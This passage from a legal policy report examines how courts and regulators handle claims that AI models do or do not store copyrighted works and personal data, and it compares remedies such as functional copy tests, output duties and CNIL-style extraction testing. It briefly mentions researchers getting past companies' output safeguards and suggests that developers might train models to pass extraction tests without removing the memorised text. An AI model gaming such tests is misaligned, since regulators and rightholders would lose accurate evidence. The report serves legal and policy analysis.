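| GPT-4 and GPT-4o contain all of nine songs' lyrics | GEMA | Finding in *GEMA* | Some matches of only about 15 words | Shown for parts, not for whole songs | Appeal pending | None after 13 months |
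| Language models store no personal data | Danish and Hamburg regulators | Guidance | Personal data extracted from models | False as a general denial | Case-by-case test from the EU's data protection board | 14 months (Denmark), 5 months (Hamburg) |
| Weights contain no personal data | Industry coalition in California | Objection to a bill | Photograph extracted from Stable Diffusion in 2023 | False as a general denial | Legislature kept AI systems in the bill but dropped the mention of weights | Before the bill passed |
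| A company can erase data that it can't correct | Italian regulator, 2023 | Order to OpenAI | Facts recovered after unlearning | True of databases, doubtful for models | None | None after more than 3 years |

In most of these cases, the contrary evidence was public before anyone relied on the premise. The Hamburg authority even discussed extraction attacks in its own paper. Slow correction is only part of the problem, because decision-makers often either did not hear the available evidence or gave it too little weight.

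One reason a contradicted premise can persist is that a litigant conceded it. Getty did not challenge the claim about storage, and Mark Walters did not challenge OpenAI's evidence about preventing errors. People who later read such a claim in a judgment may not notice that nobody contested it. The law firm CMS, for example, summarises the Getty ruling as a finding that Stable Diffusion "did not embody any infringing copies of Getty works". The summary reports the outcome accurately, but the court reached that outcome without testing any photographs.

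People also broaden findings when they repeat them. Smith's statement in *Getty* that the model stores no training data already went further than the experts' wording. A lawyer who cited *Kadrey* as proof that Llama can't reproduce books would also be overstating it, since the ruling concerned only thirteen authors. Rightholders can overstate the Munich ruling too, by applying its findings about nine songs to everything in GPT-4's training data.

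A court's decision may stand even after everyone rejects one of its premises, because another ground supports it. Meta would probably still have won in *Kadrey* if the word limit had been slightly higher, and OpenAI won in Georgia and Rome on grounds unrelated to what its models contained. Appeal courts normally ignore errors that did not affect the outcome, so the mistaken statement stays in the judgment, and the winner has no reason to correct it.

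Sometimes the alternative ground does not depend on what a model contains. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, Advocate General Szpunar suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini. That would hold whether the text came from the model's weights or from a web page.

### Who pays for the mistake

If a court wrongly accepts that a model holds no copies, rightholders bear most of the cost. They lose licence fees or damages, and the next claimant has to pay experts to rebut a finding that defendants will cite. Few can afford this. Getty is a large company, and Smith wrote that it had pursued the claims it later abandoned "at vast expense". A photographer with one memorised picture would face many of the same technical questions with far less at stake.

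The harm to individuals is less visible. If someone asked a company in Hamburg in 2024 to remove her address from a model, the company could have refused and cited the regulator's paper. If the regulator later changes its mind, nobody has to tell her, and other people may already have downloaded the weights. The AOL users had the same problem, because AOL could not recall the copies of their searches by dismissing the researcher.

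Research that contradicts a premise can also harm firms that relied on it. A company that adopted a model relying on the Hamburg paper may now need evidence that the model is anonymous or that its developer trained it lawfully, but the company usually has no access to the training data. It can cite the paper in its defence, but the paper is not binding law.

The opposite error, treating a model as a copy of works it never memorised, would instead harm developers, who might pay for licences they don't need or withdraw a product. German law gives them some protection while an appeal is pending. If GEMA enforces its bans against OpenAI now and the Munich ruling is then overturned, GEMA must compensate OpenAI for the resulting losses, and GEMA's deposit secures that claim. A rightholder who loses because of a false premise has no equivalent protection, since the developer can keep selling the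 model during the appeal without depositing anything.

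## Rules that depend less on how models work inside

A rule that relies on few factual claims about models is less likely to rely on a false one. The US Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders rely on almost none, because they depend on which data a company used. But deleting a whole model is too drastic for most disputes. Lawyers, legislators and regulators have proposed or adopted milder rules, though each still relies on some claim about models.

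### A copy only if the work is easy to extract

Lemley and Cooper derive their functional test from American copyright law, which requires a copy to hold a work stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet*, but only if a user types it in, so nobody would call Word a copy of the play. The game *No Man's Sky* generates a new planet when a player arrives, and Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably hold that the planet did not exist in the game beforehand.

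They expect a court to find a copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel in Llama 3.1 70B's weights, or at least a near-perfect blueprint for one, because the model reproduces the book so reliably.

They are less sure whether a model stores a book that it produces only once in a thousand attempts. The weights define a vast number of possible texts, most of which nobody has ever written. If the book counts as stored in the model, so should the other 999 answers, and by the same reasoning the model would store more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They tentatively conclude that such a model contains the ingredients of the book but not a copy of it.

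They acknowledge a weakness in this argument, because the memorised text may be far more probable than any alternative. It may have a probability of one in a thousand, while each alternative has one in a hundred million. The number of attempts needed to produce a passage also depends on the software that picks the tokens, so a court that counts attempts would first have to choose the software. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, the passage appears about once in 200 attempts when the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, but on the first attempt when it always picks the most probable token.

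It would also have to decide what counts as easy, because the share of the *Harry Potter* novel that Cooper and colleagues could extract from Llama 1 65B depended heavily on the minimum probability they chose.

Lemley and Cooper think courts will probably adopt the functional test, but they find the result unsatisfying. Developers who publish their weights would risk more than those who keep them private, because each download would make another copy, and Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason for that difference. Developers also can't find out which works they would need to license. Cooper's team used over a year of GPU time to test about 0.1% of the Books3 collection, which is itself a small part of Llama's training data.

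They would prefer a law that depended only on whether a model generates infringing output. Congress could do this by deleting the word "reproduced" from part of the statutory definition, but they fear that industry lobbying would make a revised act worse than the current one.

### When extraction improves after a release

Under the functional test, a model's legal status can depend on which extraction techniques are known. Suppose a company tries to extract a novel from a model, gets nothing, and publishes the weights in 2027. In 2029, researchers find a technique that extracts whole chapters with one prompt. The model's legal status could then change even though the files on people's computers are the same.

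A court could hold that the model was a copy from the start, even though the proof came later. This fits Lemley and Cooper's account of memorisation, in which a text is in the weights whether or not anyone can show it. Every download since 2027 would then have been copying, and American law doesn't require proof that the person who copied knew it was infringement. The court could instead hold that the model became a copy in 2029, so that earlier downloads were lawful. That would better protect people who relied on the company's test, but it is odd to say a file became a copy when nobody had altered it.

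Either way, the company can stop offering the weights but can't recall the copies already released or add a filter to them. If it had kept the weights on its own servers, it could have added a filter quickly and replaced the model later. British law would be more lenient toward people who imported the weights before 2029, because secondary infringement depends on what the importer knew or had reason to believe.

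Liu and colleagues extracted long passages of novels from GPT-4o, a commercial model, only after fine-tuning it. Lemley and Cooper point out that fine-tuning changes the weights, so OpenAI could argue that only the altered model readily produces the text.

### Duties on outputs

The EU has a rule close to the one Lemley and Cooper would prefer. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, and since July 2025 there has been a voluntary code of practice they can use to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) commits developers who sign it to "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms, or warn users against them if the model is open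 source, and handle complaints from rightsholders.

The drafters first tried to regulate what happens inside the model. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the second draft prescribed measures against "overfitting", or fitting a model too closely to its training data. The third draft, as Slaughter and May quote it, called for reasonable efforts against memorisation that leads a model to repeatedly produce infringing outputs. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the chair then reconsidered this measure because "memorisation" is a technical term with no legal definition. The final version mentions only outputs.

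Under a rule about outputs, a songwriter can complain by showing a prompt and ChatGPT's answer, without proving anything about the weights. Questions about outputs can also be admissible when the factual record is limited. In *Like Company v Google*, Szpunar considered the questions about the chatbot's answers admissible even though he found those about training hypothetical.

The code still depends on safeguards working well enough, and Ahmed and colleagues got past those of several companies. Even with good safeguards, signing the code does not amount to complying with copyright law. Under the Munich ruling, a developer with an excellent filter could still infringe by keeping memorised lyrics in its model's weights.

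COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights, objected to early drafts of the EU code of practice because they would in effect have required output filters, which it considers a risk to fundamental rights. Filters can match text but are bad at recognising lawful quotation or parody. The bigger gap is that users can remove the safeguards from models whose weights are published. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta, which publishes Llama's weights, declined to sign the code. Meta must still have a copyright policy, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office would begin enforcing that duty in August 2026.

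### A definition that ignores the format

California's AB 1008 uses outputs to define where personal information can exist. It took effect on January 1, 2025, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, gave the California Senate Judiciary Committee a good reason to ignore the format of the information. She said a business could use a language model to compress personal information and send it to a buyer, and argued that the law should treat this like sending a compressed spreadsheet.

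In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) advised California's privacy agency that the bill merely restated existing law. In her reading, people's rights to see, correct and delete their information apply to AI systems as they do elsewhere.

Someone still has to establish whose information a system can output. Francis and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that can output Tom Cruise's birthday. It is "capable of outputting personal information", but that isn't evidence that it can output anyone else's. The act sets no minimum probability. It also doesn't define "systems", so a chatbot that finds an address through web search might qualify even if its weights contain nothing about the person.

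The most serious limitation is that California's definition of personal information excludes much that is publicly available, including information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) keeps this exception. An earlier draft would have removed scraped web data from it, but Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop that part after industry groups objected. Developers train largely on public web pages, so a deletion request may fail regardless of what the model contains.

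### A duty to test and keep records

France's data protection authority, CNIL, instead requires anyone who trains a model on personal data to assess whether the model is anonymous under the European test and to document the answer (*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, 2026). CNIL first published this guidance on July 22, 2025, according to Bouguettaya's *France*.

The developer first looks for warning signs, such as exact birth dates, duplicated records, unusual individuals or many parameters relative to the amount of training data. The absence of these signs proves nothing, and in most cases the developer must then attack the model, preferably starting with the easiest methods.

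In CNIL's example, a hospital trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports with patients' names replaced by codes. Simple questions get the model to reveal personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are just as exposed, or it can try stronger attacks to measure the risk to patients separately. Either choice is better than relying on a general claim about language models.

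Because extraction techniques may improve, CNIL also recommends that developers regularly recheck their conclusions. If someone later extracts personal data, the developer must consider whether this is a data breach, which it may have to report within 72 hours. The developer may escape liability if its original analysis was sound, nobody could have foreseen the new technique and it responded properly. In serious cases, CNIL can still require it to retrain or withdraw the model. A model's status can therefore change without the developer being at fault, a distinction the American functional test does not make.

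The weak point is that developers choose and run the tests themselves. CNIL accepts that resistance to one attack does not show resistance to another, and its *PANAME* page notes that no common framework for privacy tests exists. The PANAME project is an 18-month effort by CNIL, France's cybersecurity agency and other public bodies to build a shared software library for such tests. According to CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), the partners launched the project in June 2025 and in March 2026 were seeking organisations to try the library.

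### Procedures for correcting courts and regulators

A court can also reach a better finding if it doesn't rely only on the parties' experts. Rule 706 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an independent expert, whom both sides can question. In the 1990s, a federal judge handling lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists, who found that the evidence did not show the implants caused the diseases at issue. In a case about an AI model, an appointed expert could report which version the parties tested and how long a passage they asked it for. But judges may defer too much to a single neutral expert, which would make that expert's mistakes harder to expose.

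Claimants also need access to the model. American court rules already allow a party to ask to inspect and test an opponent's electronic data, though developers can object that their weights are trade secrets. A judge could leave the weights on the developer's servers and let the claimant's expert submit passages and see only the probabilities the model assigns to them. The expert should include passages written after the model was trained as a control, and test the model without its output filters.

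高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the EU's AI Office has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and obtain access to them where necessary. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Anyone can report a suspected breach, but these powers don't give a songwriter evidence to use in court.

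Review clauses can stop an old premise from staying in place by default. American copyright law bans breaking digital locks, but officials can grant exemptions, which expire after three years unless renewed. A regulator could put a similar expiry date on guidance about what models contain. Someone would then have to look at the evidence again, though companies would have less certainty and three years is a long time in extraction research.

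### Certainty against accuracy

Markus Wünschelbaum, who advises the Hamburg data protection commissioner but said he was speaking for himself, argued for a clear answer on whether AI models contain personal data in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). "It's either personal data or it isn't," he said, and a regulator can't fine a company because a model might contain it. Max Schrems replied that an order to stop or delete needs less proof than a fine.

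Companies need a yes or no, as Wünschelbaum says, but the Hamburg paper gave the same "no" for everyone, including people whose addresses a model can reproduce. Drink-driving laws turn a matter of degree into a yes or no by setting a blood-alcohol limit and approving a device to measure it. Legislators could similarly set a passage length and a probability, and approve an extraction test. But the unlearning experiments suggest that developers might then train models to pass the test without removing the text, so regulators would have to keep changing the test.

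The table applies each design to errors from the earlier cases.

| Design | What it could have prevented | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Functional test | General denials that models hold copies; the Munich finding that the models held all the lyrics | Getty's concession, because nobody offered evidence of extraction |
| Duties on outputs | Italy's assumption that OpenAI could erase what it couldn't correct, if blocking was enough | Novels in published weights |
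| Format-neutral definition | Hamburg's argument from tokens | Mistakes about whether a model holds a particular person's data |
| Testing and records | Denmark's and Hamburg's general claims; doubt about which Llama versions the *Kadrey* experts tested | Anything the chosen attacks don't find |
| Court-appointed expert | The lack of token probabilities in Munich | Errors in guidance and statutes |
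| Access for claimants | GEMA's dependence on ChatGPT's answers | Cases that nobody can afford to bring |
| Review clause | Hamburg's paper remaining in circulation unrevised | Errors in final judgments |

Getty's concession is the hardest of these errors to prevent, because a judge has little reason to appoint an independent expert when the parties' experts agree.

If a model stays on a company's servers, rules about its outputs protect most people quickly and at modest cost, and the company can improve its safeguards when researchers defeat them. Thorough testing is much more valuable before a company publishes a model's weights, because the company can't fix problems in copies that people have already downloaded.
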